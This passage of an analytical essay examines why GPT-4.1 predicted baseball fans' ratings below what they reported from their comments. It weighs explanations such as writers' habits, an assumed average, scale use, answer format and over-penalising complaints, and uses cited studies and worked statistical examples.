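If the gap comes from the writer, people should also have trouble working out what writers meant. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Glazier, Boydstun and Feezell asked survey respondents to categorise their own written answers, then compared their choices with those of trained researchers. Agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The disagreements were also systematic, so they were not just random mistakes.

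This is the best evidence for the view among studies that don't involve a language model. It shows that trained readers can miss what a writer meant, even when they have the full text and a set of definitions. But the respondents chose categories, not ratings, and kappa measures the amount of agreement, not the direction of disagreement, so it cannot show that readers take comments to be more negative than their writers intended.

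Researchers have also suggested that unhappy people are more likely to comment. *Open-Ended Survey Questions* (2014) found that some groups of former students were more likely than others to answer the open questions in an alumni survey, and offered negativity bias as one of three possible reasons. A tendency for unhappy people to comment more could fill a survey with complaints, but it would not explain why the people who complain give higher ratings than their comments suggest. Also, every fan in the baseball sample had both commented and given a rating.

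Online reviews allow a more direct comparison of words and numbers. In *Fault of Our Stars*, Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026) examined 16,156 English-language reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. They counted 1 or 2 stars as negative, 3 as neutral and 4 or 5 as positive, and used a small language model to sort the text into the same three categories. The star and text classifications differed in 3,005 reviews, or 18.6%. The table breaks down these mismatches.

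| Model's reading of the text | 1–2 stars | 3 stars | 4–5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.7% | 38.4% | (match) |
| Neutral | 5.3% | (match) | 28.3% |
| Negative | (match) | 16.9% | 7.3% |

The text was less favourable than the stars in 52.5% of mismatched reviews and more favourable in 47.4%, so reviewers showed hardly any general tendency to write more harshly than they rated. Only about 220 reviews, or 1.4% of the total, had negative text with 4 or 5 stars, the closest match to the happy fan who complains. There may have been so few because reviewers were not asked why they had chosen their rating.

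The 18.6% mismatch rate is also less reliable than it looks. On 300 reviews that people had labelled by hand, the model was right 83% of the time, so its error rate of 17% was nearly as high as the mismatch rate in the full collection. Abaiyan and colleagues did not check the mismatched reviews by hand, and they acknowledge that some may be the model's mistakes. Because the study relied on a model to read the text, it cannot show whether the mismatches come from the writers or the model.

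An earlier study has the same limitation. *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews* (2017) used a classifier on about 160,000 hotel reviews from Tripadvisor and found that most mismatches between text and score were in reviews with 2 or 4 stars, where the text mixed praise with complaints. People have the most freedom in choosing a number when the text is mixed, but a classifier is also most likely to make mistakes on such text.

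One of Abaiyan and colleagues' findings is harder to attribute to the model. Positive text with only 3 stars made up 27.4% of the mismatches among people who had posted five reviews or fewer, but 40.4% among those who had posted more than a hundred. Experienced reviewers seem to hold back their top ratings. If so, the same words go with different ratings depending on who wrote them, and a reader needs to know something about the writer to predict the rating accurately.

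### Why missing information does not explain a low average

Suppose that comments do leave out much of what goes into a rating. A model without that information will often be wrong, but it has no reason to be wrong in one direction. Let *R* be the reported rating, *T* the comment, and *m*(*T*) the average rating given by fans who write that comment. A predictor that knew these averages would predict *m*(*T*) every time. Its mean signed error, with E standing for an average over all fans, would be:

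E[*m*(*T*) − *R*] = E[E(*R* | *T*)] − E[*R*] = E[*R*] − E[*R*] = 0

Suppose that five fans each write only that the food queue took 40 minutes, and that they give ratings of 10, 9, 9, 7 and 5, an average of 8. A predictor calibrated to this group will predict 8 for all of them. Its errors are −2, −1, −1, +1 and +3, so its mean absolute error is 1.6 points but its mean signed error is zero. A model that predicts 6 for all five from the same comments has a mean signed error of −2.

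Errors from missing information average zero over the whole group but not at each reported rating, so missing information can explain some of the low predictions for happy fans. It can also explain why GPT-4.1 often missed by more than a point, but not, by itself, why the predictions were too low on average.

Hong and colleagues do not make this distinction in their second paper, where they argue that under-prediction "follows directly" from the model seeing what fans described but not how they weighed it, and that no engineering can close this part of the gap. That is true of the scatter but not of the low average, as they recognise in their first paper when they suggest a lookup table that replaces each predicted rating with the average rating reported by fans with that prediction. The table would add no information about any individual fan, but it would remove the average shortfall from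 the data used to build it.

### Why both views can be true

A good reply to this argument is that GPT-4.1 was not given *m*(*T*). It had no examples from these surveys, so it had to estimate how baseball fans' comments relate to their ratings. If fans leave out the good parts of the day and the model treats each comment as representative of the whole day, its predictions will be too low. The fans' habits then contribute to the shortfall, but only because the model lacks information about them or doesn't adjust for them.

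If *g*(*T*) is the model's prediction for comment *T*, the model's mean signed error is the average of *g*(*T*) − *m*(*T*). Fans' habits determine *m*, while the model's training and the prompt determine *g*. The mean signed error shows how far apart the two are on average, but not which of them is unusual.

In the food queue example, fans who write the comment give an average rating of 8, and the model predicts 6. If people reading the same comment would guess 7, one point of the shortfall comes from something that also misleads people, and the other comes from the model. If people would also guess 6, the whole shortfall comes from something that misleads people too. Dividing up the shortfall therefore requires a comparison with human readers. Even then, the model's share could come from a lower estimate of the average rating rather than from how it handles complaints.

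The review explanation depends on part of this view. A link between complaints and low ratings learned from reviews would make a model predict survey ratings too low only if satisfied fans complain more freely in surveys than satisfied customers do in reviews. GPT-4.1 showed no average bias on the consumer-goods support conversations, where customers were not explaining a score. This also suggests that writers' habits matter, although the conversations differed from the baseball surveys in other ways too.

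### Inflated ratings

So far the reported rating has served as the correct answer. Hong and colleagues' second paper raises the possibility that it is too high, because people want to give a socially acceptable answer, want to appear consistent, or feel they should approve of something they chose to attend. A fan who felt the day was worth a 7 might then report a 9. The comment would reflect the 7, and a model that predicted a 7 would match the fan's experience but be two points below the reported rating.

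Politeness is not a very convincing explanation for high ratings with negative comments. A fan who is too polite to give a low rating would presumably soften the comment as well, but the fans with the largest prediction errors wrote about rip-offs and threats. Abaiyan and colleagues call people who combine negative text with 4 or 5 stars "Polite Inflators", but the study did not measure their motive, so the name is a guess.

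Loyalty is more plausible. Hong and colleagues point out that a lifelong supporter's attachment to the team can raise the rating without appearing in the comment, since it isn't something that happened that day. Someone who loves the team may have enjoyed the day more than a neutral visitor who stood in the same queue, in which case the rating is accurate and the comment is incomplete. The rating is inflated only if the fan gave a higher number than they thought the day deserved, to support the team or avoid seeming disloyal.

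Hong and colleagues do not rule out inflated ratings, but they doubt that inflation explains the model's errors well, because it should raise all ratings by about the same amount, while the errors vary a great deal with the type of comment. The assumption that inflation is uniform is questionable. A fan who thought the day was worth a 10 cannot give a higher rating, but a loyal fan with a complaint can, and has a reason to. Inflation could therefore be largest for the comments where the model's predictions are furthest below the reported ratings.

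The baseball surveys contain no separate measure of how much fans enjoyed the day, so they cannot show whether the ratings were inflated. Clubs could still test whether loyalty matters by comparing season-ticket holders with first-time visitors who wrote similar comments. If loyalty raises ratings without affecting the comments, the predictions should be further below the reported ratings for season-ticket holders than for first-time visitors. GPT-4.1's task was to estimate the reported rating, whether or not it was inflated, and a model that accounted for how loyal fans rate their days out would have predicted higher ratings.

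## The view that the scale, the answer format or the expected average is at fault

A model can weigh complaints correctly and still predict ratings that are too low. Its predictions may be based on too low an average, it may use the scale more harshly than customers do, or the form of the question may push its answers down. Any of these errors could occur even if none of the comments contained complaints.

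In the baseball surveys, errors of this kind could explain much of what happens at the top and bottom of the scale. A wrong average is a poor explanation for the middle, where the shortfall is largest.

### Assuming the wrong average

A comment rarely fully determines the rating, so a good guess combines what the comment suggests with the base rate, meaning how common each rating is. If a fan writes only that they went on Saturday with their brother, the best guess is close to the average for all fans, which was 7.68 in the baseball surveys.

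Neither baseball prompt gave GPT-4.1 this figure, so the model had to rely on its own estimate of a typical rating. The midpoint of the scale, 5, is an obvious candidate.

Suppose that a model makes its predictions with the formula below, where the signal is the rating that the comment suggests on its own. (The weights are invented.)

predicted rating = 0.7 × signal + 0.3 × assumed average

If the model correctly assumes an average of 7.68, it predicts 7.9 for a comment with a signal of 8. If it assumes an average of 5, it predicts 7.1 for the same comment. The lower average reduces every prediction by 0.3 × (7.68 − 5), or 0.80. Assuming the wrong average could therefore produce most of the observed shortfall of 0.96, even if the model interpreted every comment correctly.

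The weights are roughly realistic. If the signal is the fan's rating plus random noise, the best weight for it is the square of its correlation with the rating. GPT-4.1's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the reported ratings, which gives a weight of 0.67.

It is less clear that a model would assume an average of 5, since the usual online review score is close to the fans' average. Neither baseball study asked GPT-4.1 to estimate the average rating, or tested whether giving it the true average raised its predictions.

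### Regression to the mean

Guesses that lean toward an average are too low for people with high ratings and too high for people with low ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The table shows the errors the formula would produce at several reported ratings if the signal matched the reported rating on average. The last column shows GPT-4.1's actual mean signed errors from the first baseball study.

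| Reported rating | Formula, assuming 7.68 | Formula, assuming 5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.30 | +1.50 | +1.86 |
| 3 | +1.40 | +0.60 | −0.07 |
| 5 | +0.80 | 0.00 | −1.43 |
| 6 | +0.50 | −0.30 | −1.96 |
| 7 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −1.82 |
| 8 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −1.54 |
| 9 | −0.40 | −1.20 | −1.19 |
| 10 | −0.70 | −1.50 | −0.48 |

Regression to the mean can explain why GPT-4.1 predicted too high a rating for fans who reported a 0, and an assumed average of 5 gives almost exactly the right error for fans who reported a 9. But neither leaning toward 5 nor leaning toward 7.68 explains the predictions in the middle of the scale, which averaged about 3.6 for fans who reported a 5 and about 4.0 for fans who reported a 6. Leaning toward 5, however heavily, could not bring either average below 5, and leaning toward 7.68 would raise both.

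The formula gives the average the same weight for every comment, but a sensible guesser would rely on it more when a comment is vague or mixed. Delighted fans tend to write clearly, which could explain why the error is so small for those who reported a 10. But varying the weights does not explain the predictions for fans who reported a 5 or a 6. To produce those predictions, the model would have to expect an average below 3.6, which would be a strange assumption about people who chose to attend a ballgame.

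The calibration figures support the same conclusion. Predictions of 6 and 10 went with average reported ratings only 2.5 points apart, so GPT-4.1 exaggerated the differences between fans over this range. Hong and colleagues describe the predicted scale as compressed, which would mean that the model instead made fans look more alike than they were. GPT-4.1 seems to have relied too little on an average, if it relied on one at all.

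### The limits of the scale

Hong and colleagues emphasise that 86% of the predictions that missed by two points or more were too low, but the limits of the scale also affect this count. When a fan reported a 9 or a 10, a miss of that size can only be too low, even if the model is fair. Such counts therefore overstate bias when most ratings are high.

The problem gets worse as the misses get larger. A prediction could be five or more points too high only for the 18% of fans who reported a 5 or less, while it could be five or more points too low for the 88% who reported a 5 or more. The finding that 96% of misses this large were too low is therefore weak evidence of bias.

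The 86% figure holds up better, because the limits of the scale were not inflating it. Going by the error rates at each rating, fans who reported a 9 or a 10 account for about 650 of the roughly 3,060 misses of two points or more. Fans who reported a 0 or a 1, for whom a large miss can only be upward, account for about 230. Excluding both groups raises the share of large misses that are too low from 86% to about 91%.

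The fans who reported a 5 provide the clearest check because the model could err by up to five points in either direction. In the first study, the model's mean absolute error for these fans was 1.72 and its mean signed error was −1.43, so downward errors made up more than 90% of the total absolute error.

### Where models place texts on a scale

Even a model that interpreted a comment correctly and had the right average could give the wrong number, because it might not use the numbers as customers do. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked five openly available models to score political texts from 1 to 9. The models scored survey answers about immigration for fear, campaign advertisements for negativity, and statements from congressional hearings for grandstanding. For comparison, people had judged the texts two at a time,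 and a statistical model turned their choices into a score for each text.

Each model's scores bunched at a few values, which differed between models. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Its scores still put them in nearly the same order as people's did, but were a poor measure of how much more negative one advertisement was than another. Licht and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to produce numbers that are common in their training text. In one large text collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

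Hong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models avoid the ends of a scale, but one of the two scores Llama gave most often was the lowest available. The results instead show that predictions bunch on a few scores, which lowers the average prediction only if those scores are lower than the ones customers would choose. This would happen, for example, if a model gave a 4 to every lukewarm comment and the customers who write such comments usually gave a 6.

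Something like this may have happened in the baseball surveys. Hong and colleagues' chart of the first study's predictions shows fewer 9s and 10s than the fans gave, and more 2s, 3s and 4s. Only about 8% of fans gave a 2, 3 or 4. Disappointed fans more often chose a 5 or a 6, so a model that took 3 to be the normal score for a disappointing day would predict scores that were too low. But over-penalising complaints would produce the same chart, so the chart cannot show which happened.

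#### Ratings without complaints

Models also get ratings wrong when the text contains no complaint. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 people had said how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. Their answers ran from 1 to 5 and averaged 4.0. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product descriptions and asked them to answer as customers of a given age, income and so on.

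When the models had to reply with a number, they usually chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5. They still ranked the products fairly well, because they gave their occasional 2s and 4s to the right products. Maier and colleagues then let the models answer in a sentence, and compared its meaning with five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale. This brought the spread of answers much closer to the real one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.88 on a measure where 1 means identical distributions.

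The models could evidently represent customers much more realistically than they did when they had to choose a number directly. This is the best evidence that asking directly for a number can by itself produce low ratings. But these models were inventing a customer's opinion, while GPT-4.1 was reading a real one, and its predictions did not cluster in the middle of the scale. It predicted a 10 for 62% of the fans who reported a 10.

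Another of Maier and colleagues' results looks more like the baseball pattern. When the models answered in sentences, their average scores varied more between products than people's did, and they rated the less attractive products lower than people did. The models read no customer comments, so misjudged complaints cannot explain this result. They seem to have treated mild lack of interest as more negative than real customers would.

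#### The length and wording of the scale

The length of the scale also affects how closely models agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six standard tests covering subjects such as summary quality and toxicity. Both groups could use fractions, so the longer scales did not allow finer distinctions. Across all the items, people and models agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale, which the baseball surveys used.

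Li and colleagues measured how closely the scores agreed, not whether the models' scores were too low. Their finding therefore does not show that the five-point scale is why GPT-4.1 had no average bias on the consumer-goods support conversations. The baseball shortfall would still be about 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so converting units does not remove the difference between the two sets of results.

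Explaining what each number means can move a model's scores in either direction. When Kucia and colleagues replaced their brief instruction with a full marking guide, all five models became less harsh on student essays given one overall mark, but harsher on essays given separate marks for content, organisation and language. At least part of the models' harshness therefore came from how the prompt described the scale. The original baseball prompt specified only that 10 was best, and the reworded one gave only the range.

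### How the answer format changes a judgement

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, the 2025 comparison of models' sentiment judgements with human ones, provides the clearest evidence that the form of a question can make a model more negative. It tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 213 news headlines. The models played survey respondents with assigned backgrounds and judged each headline twice, once from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive) and once as either positive or negative.

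On the scale, 39.9% of the models' answers fell on the positive side, compared with only 24.6% for the two-way choice. The two options were labelled K and L, and the labels swapped meanings halfway through, so a preference for one letter could not have caused the drop.

The models also favoured the word "no". They judged headlines positive in 23.2% of answers when asked whether a headline was positive, and in 59.3% when asked whether it was negative, where "no" meant positive. They were harsher in two-way choices outside sentiment analysis as well. On 210 statements about values and policy, such as whether abortion should be legal, support fell from 74.5% on a 0-to-10 scale to 60.7% with a yes-or-no question.

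These results suggest another explanation for the French product reviews, where GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini misclassified far more positive reviews than negative ones. That test also used a two-way choice, so the models may have leaned negative because of the format rather than anything they had learned about complaints. The answer format is a less likely cause of the baseball shortfall, because GPT-4.1 predicted on a scale, where the five models showed no significant overall bias compared with human judgements.

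Other research suggests that much of the models' tendency to answer "no" comes from a preference for the word rather than a negative opinion. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts. Some versions of the questions offered a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void", and others asked for a yes or a no. In English, the yes-or-no versions produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to "no", depending on the model. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant that they agreed. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

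*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* asked four models the same factual questions in two formats, one requiring a yes or a no and the other offering a choice between two full statements. The models favoured negative answers more in the yes-or-no format. This difference was largest when the models lacked the knowledge to answer, and it usually shrank when the prompt supplied the relevant facts or allowed "I don't know".

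A default answer may work in a similar way in rating prediction. When a comment contains little information about the rating, the model has to use some default number. If that number is too low, it will lower the predictions most for the least informative comments. GPT-4.1 almost never used its option to decline.

### Telling a wrong average from an over-penalty

Assuming too low an average should lower the predictions for all comments, especially vague ones, whereas an over-penalty affects only comments that contain a complaint. The table compares a model that assumes an average of 5 with one that knows the true average but subtracts one point too many for a complaint. The weights are again invented.

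| Comment | Weight on the assumed average | Error from assuming 5 | Error from over-penalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, no complaint | 0.8 | −2.14 | 0 |
| Clear praise, no complaint | 0.1 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Praise and a complaint | 0.3 | −0.80 | −1.00 |

The two models make similar errors on the comment with a complaint, so a study of only happy fans who complain could not distinguish them. Their errors on the vague comment are clearly different.

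Comparing predictions for the same comment with and without a complaint also separates the effect of the complaint from that of the average the model assumes. If the weights stay at 0.7 for the comment's signal and 0.3 for the assumed average, a complaint that lowers the signal by 2 points lowers the prediction by 1.4 points, whatever that average is.

This works less well if the complaint also makes the comment harder to interpret. Suppose clear praise has a signal of 10 and the model gives the assumed average a weight of 0.1. A complaint lowers the signal to 8 and, because the comment is now mixed, raises that weight to 0.4. A model that assumes an average of 5 predicts 9.5 without the complaint and 6.8 with it, a drop of 2.7 points. For a model that assumes the true average of 7.68, the drop is 1.9 points. The first model therefore appears to over-penalise the complaint by 0.8 points,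 although it interpreted the complaint correctly. Telling it the true average would remove this false over-penalty but not a real one.

Harsh use of the scale is harder to distinguish from over-penalising complaints, because both mainly affect comments from people who were less than delighted. Lukewarm comments without a complaint are the best test. If a fan writes that the day was fine but nothing special, and the model predicts a 4 where human readers would guess a 6, the error cannot come from a complaint.

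## Whether the errors follow the complaints in the baseball surveys

If GPT-4.1 over-penalises complaints, its predictions should fall furthest below fans' own ratings when a comment contains a complaint, and above all when that comment is otherwise warm. Hong and colleagues examined this in their second baseball study by sorting the comments by wording and topic, rewording the prompt, changing the model, and checking whether the error depended on how fans rated parking, food and staff. They conclude that the model has a bias against negative wording, which a better prompt can partly correct. But most of their results would look much the same if the model's predictions were simply too low for everyone.

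### Results by type of text

Hong and colleagues used lists of positive and negative keywords to divide the comments into four groups. The last two columns of the table are for the reworded prompt, and the final column is calculated from their figures.

| Keywords in the comment | Number of fans | Within one point, original prompt | Within one point, reworded prompt | Mean absolute error | Largest possible share of the shortfall |
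|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 4,239 | 83% | 86% | 0.69 | 0.29 points |
| Positive and negative | 767 | 68% | 68% | 1.20 | 0.09 points |
| Neither | 4,189 | 55% | 58% | 1.58 | 0.66 points |
| Negative only | 801 | 42% | 44% | 2.06 | 0.17 points |

The 42-point gap between the positive-only and negative-only comments is the largest effect in the study. Hong and colleagues take it as a sign that the wording of a comment limits accuracy far more than the prompt or the model does.

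The gap alone does not show an over-penalty, because agreement within one point does not distinguish predictions that are too high from those that are too low. Some of the misses on negative comments must be too high, since the model was off by two points or more for 68% of fans who reported a 0, and no prediction can be below 0. Positive-only comments probably come mostly from delighted fans, whose ratings are easy to get nearly right. The model came within one point for 93% of fans who reported a 10. Even a model that weighed complaints perfectly would therefore probably do better on the positive comments.

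The study does not give the mean signed error for each group, but its other figures limit how large that error can be. A group's mean signed error can't be larger in size than its mean absolute error, and the two are equal in size only if every error goes in the same direction. Multiplying a group's mean absolute error by its share of fans therefore gives the most it can contribute to the overall shortfall, which was 0.83 points with this prompt.

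The two groups with negative keywords can together account for at most 0.26 points of the shortfall. At least 0.57 points, more than two-thirds of it, must come from comments without negative keywords. Predictions for comments with no keywords at all must be at least two-thirds of a point too low on average.

Either much of the shortfall has nothing to do with complaints, or the keyword lists miss many complaints. They certainly miss some, because people often complain by stating a fact, such as "a 40-minute line", without using a negative word. *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training* (2021) found that 27% of the restaurant reviews and 30% of the laptop reviews in a standard test set expressed an opinion without any opinion words. In the baseball surveys, 42% of comments contained no keyword of either kind, although fans were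 explaining a rating and typically wrote about 350 characters. One fan who reported a 9 wrote about an obstructed view and being unable to see the pitcher or the batter. The model predicted a 2, but a keyword list could easily miss the complaint.

Complaints can also end up in the positive-only group. Aithal and Tan found that negative reviews are full of positive words, and some of the baseball comments are heavily sarcastic. One fan wrote "I appreciated waiting in the long concession lines" and said they "loved" the resulting strain in their neck. The fan reported a 10, and the model predicted a 3. A word list that includes "appreciated" and "loved" would count the comment as praise.

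The keyword groups are therefore too crude to show where the complaints are. This weakens the cases for and against an over-penalty about equally.

The models' own labels for how clearly a comment points to one rating are no better for finding the mixed comments. GPT-4.1 labelled 59% of comments "High" with the original prompt and 81% with the reworded one, while GPT-5.2 labelled 47% "High". The comments were the same, so the label depends heavily on the prompt and the model.

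Mixed comments deserve the closest attention. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), newer models agreed with human annotators on 92% to 95% of statements from film reviews, and most disagreements involved statements with both praise and criticism. The human annotator labelled "light, cute and forgettable" as positive. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini both labelled it as negative, with the explanation that "forgettable" outweighed the mild praise. An over-penalty would look like this, but the study doesn't report how many disagreements went in that direction.

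### Queues and parking

Hong and colleagues also searched the comments for particular topics. The model missed by two points or more on 39% of comments that mentioned lines or waiting, compared with 29% of those that did not. It missed by that much on 38% of comments about parking, traffic or getting out of the ballpark, 41% of comments that mentioned both topics, and 28% of those that mentioned neither.

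They describe these searches as rough indicators, not evidence of cause, but they also say a model with a learned negativity bias would produce these results. That is true, and in most of the extra misses the predicted rating was probably too low, as it was in 86% of all misses this large. But other explanations would also fit the results.

Fans who write about queues are probably less likely to give a 10, and other ratings are harder to predict whatever the fan writes about. The model missed by two points or more for only 7% of fans who reported a 10, but for about 45% of those who reported a 7 or 8. About 32% of all fans gave a 10. If only 16% of fans who mentioned queues did so, with 7s and 8s making up the difference, their miss rate would be about 6 percentage points higher for that reason alone, which is more than half of the 10-point gap.

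A comment can also mention a topic without complaining about it. "No line at the gate" and "parking was easy" contain the same words as complaints about lines and parking. A topic can also come up in a comment that is mainly about something else. One fan waited two hours at the front of a line for a promotional jersey and was turned away for having the wrong type of ticket. The fan reported a 10 and the model predicted a 3. The comment mentions a line, but the wait was hardly the main grievance.

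### The reworded prompt

The reworded prompt had three steps. GPT-4.1 was to treat any overall verdict or rating stated in the comment as primary. If there was none, it was to weigh the positives against the negatives. Finally, it was not to "over-penalize a minor complaint" in an otherwise strongly positive comment.

With this prompt, the mean signed error shrank from −0.96 to −0.83. Hong and colleagues interpret this as the correction of a learned bias against negative words. Potteiger makes the same argument in his essay on self-coded data, noting that the gain was uniform across types of text, which he says is what "bias correction looks like".

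The gain was not quite uniform. Agreement within one point rose by two or three percentage points in three of the groups but stayed at 68% for comments with both positive and negative keywords, the group for which the third step was written. Misses fell proportionally most for positive-only comments, from 17% to 14%, although these should have contained the fewest complaints. Even a uniform gain would not favour the over-penalty explanation, because telling a model to stop over-penalising complaints should help only with comments that contain them. A prompt that made the model more generous to everyone would help in every group.

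The mixed group has only 767 comments, so a gain of three percentage points in agreement would have meant 23 more fans, and a real gain of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed. The keyword lists probably also put many mixed comments in the group with no keywords, where agreement did rise.

Agreement within one point is also a poor measure of this change. The two prompts gave the same prediction for 79% of comments and differed by more than one point for only 0.2%. Raising a prediction by one point brings it within one point of the reported rating only if it was exactly two points too low. If a fan reported an 8 and the prediction rose from 4 to 5, the prediction would be closer, but the agreement figure would not change. The instruction also covers only minor complaints, while many of the largest errors involved serious ones, such as being threatened by security.

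The lack of improvement on mixed comments is therefore weak evidence against an over-penalty. The results at the two ends of the scale are more informative, because errors at each end can go in only one direction.

| Prompt and model | Mean signed error, all fans | Average miss for fans who reported a 0 (too high) | Average miss for fans who reported a 10 (too low) | Share of reported 10s predicted as 10 |
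|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.86 | 0.52 | 62% |
| Reworded, GPT-4.1 | −0.83 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 68% |
| Reworded, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.18 | 2.44 | 1.16 | 12% |
| Reworded, GPT-5.2 | −1.09 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 50% |

The reworded prompt raised GPT-4.1's predictions by about 0.14 points for fans who reported a 0 and by 0.10 for fans who reported a 10. The average rise for everyone in between works out at about 0.14. Few people who rate a day 0 out of 10 write a strongly positive comment with one minor complaint, so the third step should not have changed their predictions. But their predictions rose about as much as the others and became less accurate. The rewording seems to have raised predictions generally, not just for positive comments with a minor complaint.

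Some of the effect may still have been specific to complaints. GPT-4.1 already predicted a 10 for 62% of the fans who reported a 10, and those predictions could not go higher. Among the other 38%, the rise must have averaged about a quarter of a point, which is more than for the fans who reported a 0. The fans in that 38% were happy but their comments did not sound entirely so, and they are the ones whose predictions an instruction about minor complaints should raise.

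Language-model graders often respond to a hint of leniency in this general way. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested how much the wording of instructions affects a grader's marks. Gemma 3 27B's average error was −1.5 with a neutral prompt, +2.3 with a lenient one and −11.5 with a strict one. A phrase such as "do not over-penalize" could have a milder version of the lenient prompt's effect, whatever the comment says.

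The reworded prompt also differed from the original in ways unrelated to complaints. It dropped the instruction that GPT-4.1 use only evidence in the fan's text. This alone could have raised the predictions, because it left the model freer to assume that a fan had enjoyed the parts of the day they didn't mention. The new prompt also asked for a written rationale. Hong and colleagues say at one point that the rationale made the model weigh the evidence more carefully, but they later acknowledge that the model wrote it after choosing the rating, so it can't have affected the choice.

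Running the prompt with and without each change would show which one mattered. Until someone does that, the 0.13-point improvement is evidence that wording can raise the predictions, but not that GPT-4.1 had been over-penalising complaints. Hong and colleagues also cite the essay-marking study to support their claim that this bias is well established, although in some of its settings Kucia and colleagues had too little data to detect any average bias.

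### Comparing the three GPT models

Hong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1-mini had the largest shortfall because it could not tell a negative remark from a bad experience overall. Judging by the table, a simpler reason is that it rarely predicted a 10. Of the fans who reported a 10, it predicted a 10 for only 12% but came within one point for 77%, so it usually gave them a 9.

With the same prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's shortfall was larger than GPT-4.1's, and these fans account for about two-thirds of the difference. For fans who reported a 5, 6 or 7, where complaints should cause the largest errors, the two models' average misses were within 0.1 points of each other. GPT-4.1-mini's extra shortfall therefore seems to come mainly from how it uses the top of the scale.

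With the same prompt, GPT-5.2's predictions were lower than GPT-4.1's by 0.33 points for fans who reported a 0 and by 0.21 points for fans who reported a 10. It also missed by more on average for every reported rating from 3 to 9. The lower predictions made it more accurate for the fans who reported the lowest ratings and less accurate for nearly everyone else, as one would expect from a model that predicts lower ratings in general.

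Differences in severity like this are common. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose essay scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Moving to a newer version in the same family shifted scores by as much as 13% of the scale. GPT-5.2's predictions averaged 0.26 points below GPT-4.1's, or 2.6% of the baseball scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which used models to judge whether answers were correct, replacing one model with another changed accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points but leniency by 23.2. Switching models can easily lower predictions even if the new model understands complaints at least as well as the old one.

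### Ratings of parking, food and staff

After explaining their overall rating, fans rated seven aspects of the day. Hong and colleagues compared these ratings with GPT-4.1's predictions in the first study.

| Aspect | Correlation with predicted rating | Correlation with reported rating |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Concessions | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Entertainment | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Seat and view | 0.43 | 0.49 |
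| Merchandise | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Parking | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Leaving the car park | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The two columns are very similar. The predictions correlated far more strongly with the overall rating (0.82) than with any one aspect, so they did not just reflect parking or food. Hong and colleagues then correlated the signed error with each aspect rating and found values between −0.03 and +0.05. They argue that if the model gave too much weight to parking complaints, the error would correlate with the parking ratings, and that the shortfall must therefore come from something more general.

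These near-zero correlations add less than they seem to, because they follow almost automatically from the table. If *P* is the predicted rating, *R* the reported rating and *A* the rating of an aspect, then:

corr(*P* − *R*, *A*) = [corr(*P*, *A*) × SD(*P*) − corr(*R*, *A*) × SD(*R*)] / SD(*P* − *R*)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. When the predicted and reported ratings have similar SDs and similar correlations with an aspect, the two terms in the brackets nearly cancel.

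Rating an aspect is also different from complaining about it. A fan can rate the parking 3 and never mention it, or rate it 7 and still complain about the price. GPT-4.1 saw only the comments, so only written complaints could affect its predictions. If few fans wrote about parking, the correlation would mostly reflect fans who didn't, which would hide any effect of those complaints.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of fans complain about parking in their comments, that they rate the parking 2.5 points lower than everyone else does, and that the model predicts their overall ratings an extra 1.5 points too low. If 2.5 and 1.5 are also the standard deviations of the parking ratings and the errors, the correlation between them is 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 0.05, which is within the range Hong and colleagues found. If each of the seven aspects drew complaints from a different 5% of fans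 in the same way, the complaints would lower the average prediction by about half a point, more than half of the original shortfall, but none of the correlations would stand out.

A second effect could also hide an over-penalty. Fans who rate the parking badly tend to give lower overall ratings, and the model's predictions are too high for the lowest overall ratings. This lowers the correlation, which over-penalising parking complaints would raise.

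The correlations make it unlikely that one common complaint, such as parking, causes most of the shortfall, but the model could still over-penalise complaints in general. In their second study, Hong and colleagues say that the error depends on how much of the comment a fan devotes to what went wrong. This is reasonable, but they did not measure it.

### A more informative comparison

The most useful missing result is the mean signed error for comments with and without a complaint, compared at the same predicted rating. In the first study, fans with a predicted rating of 6 reported an average of 7.4. If those who complained and those who didn't both averaged about 7.4, the model was guessing too low in general. If those who complained averaged 8 and the others 6.8, the model was lowering its predictions too much for complaints among these fans.

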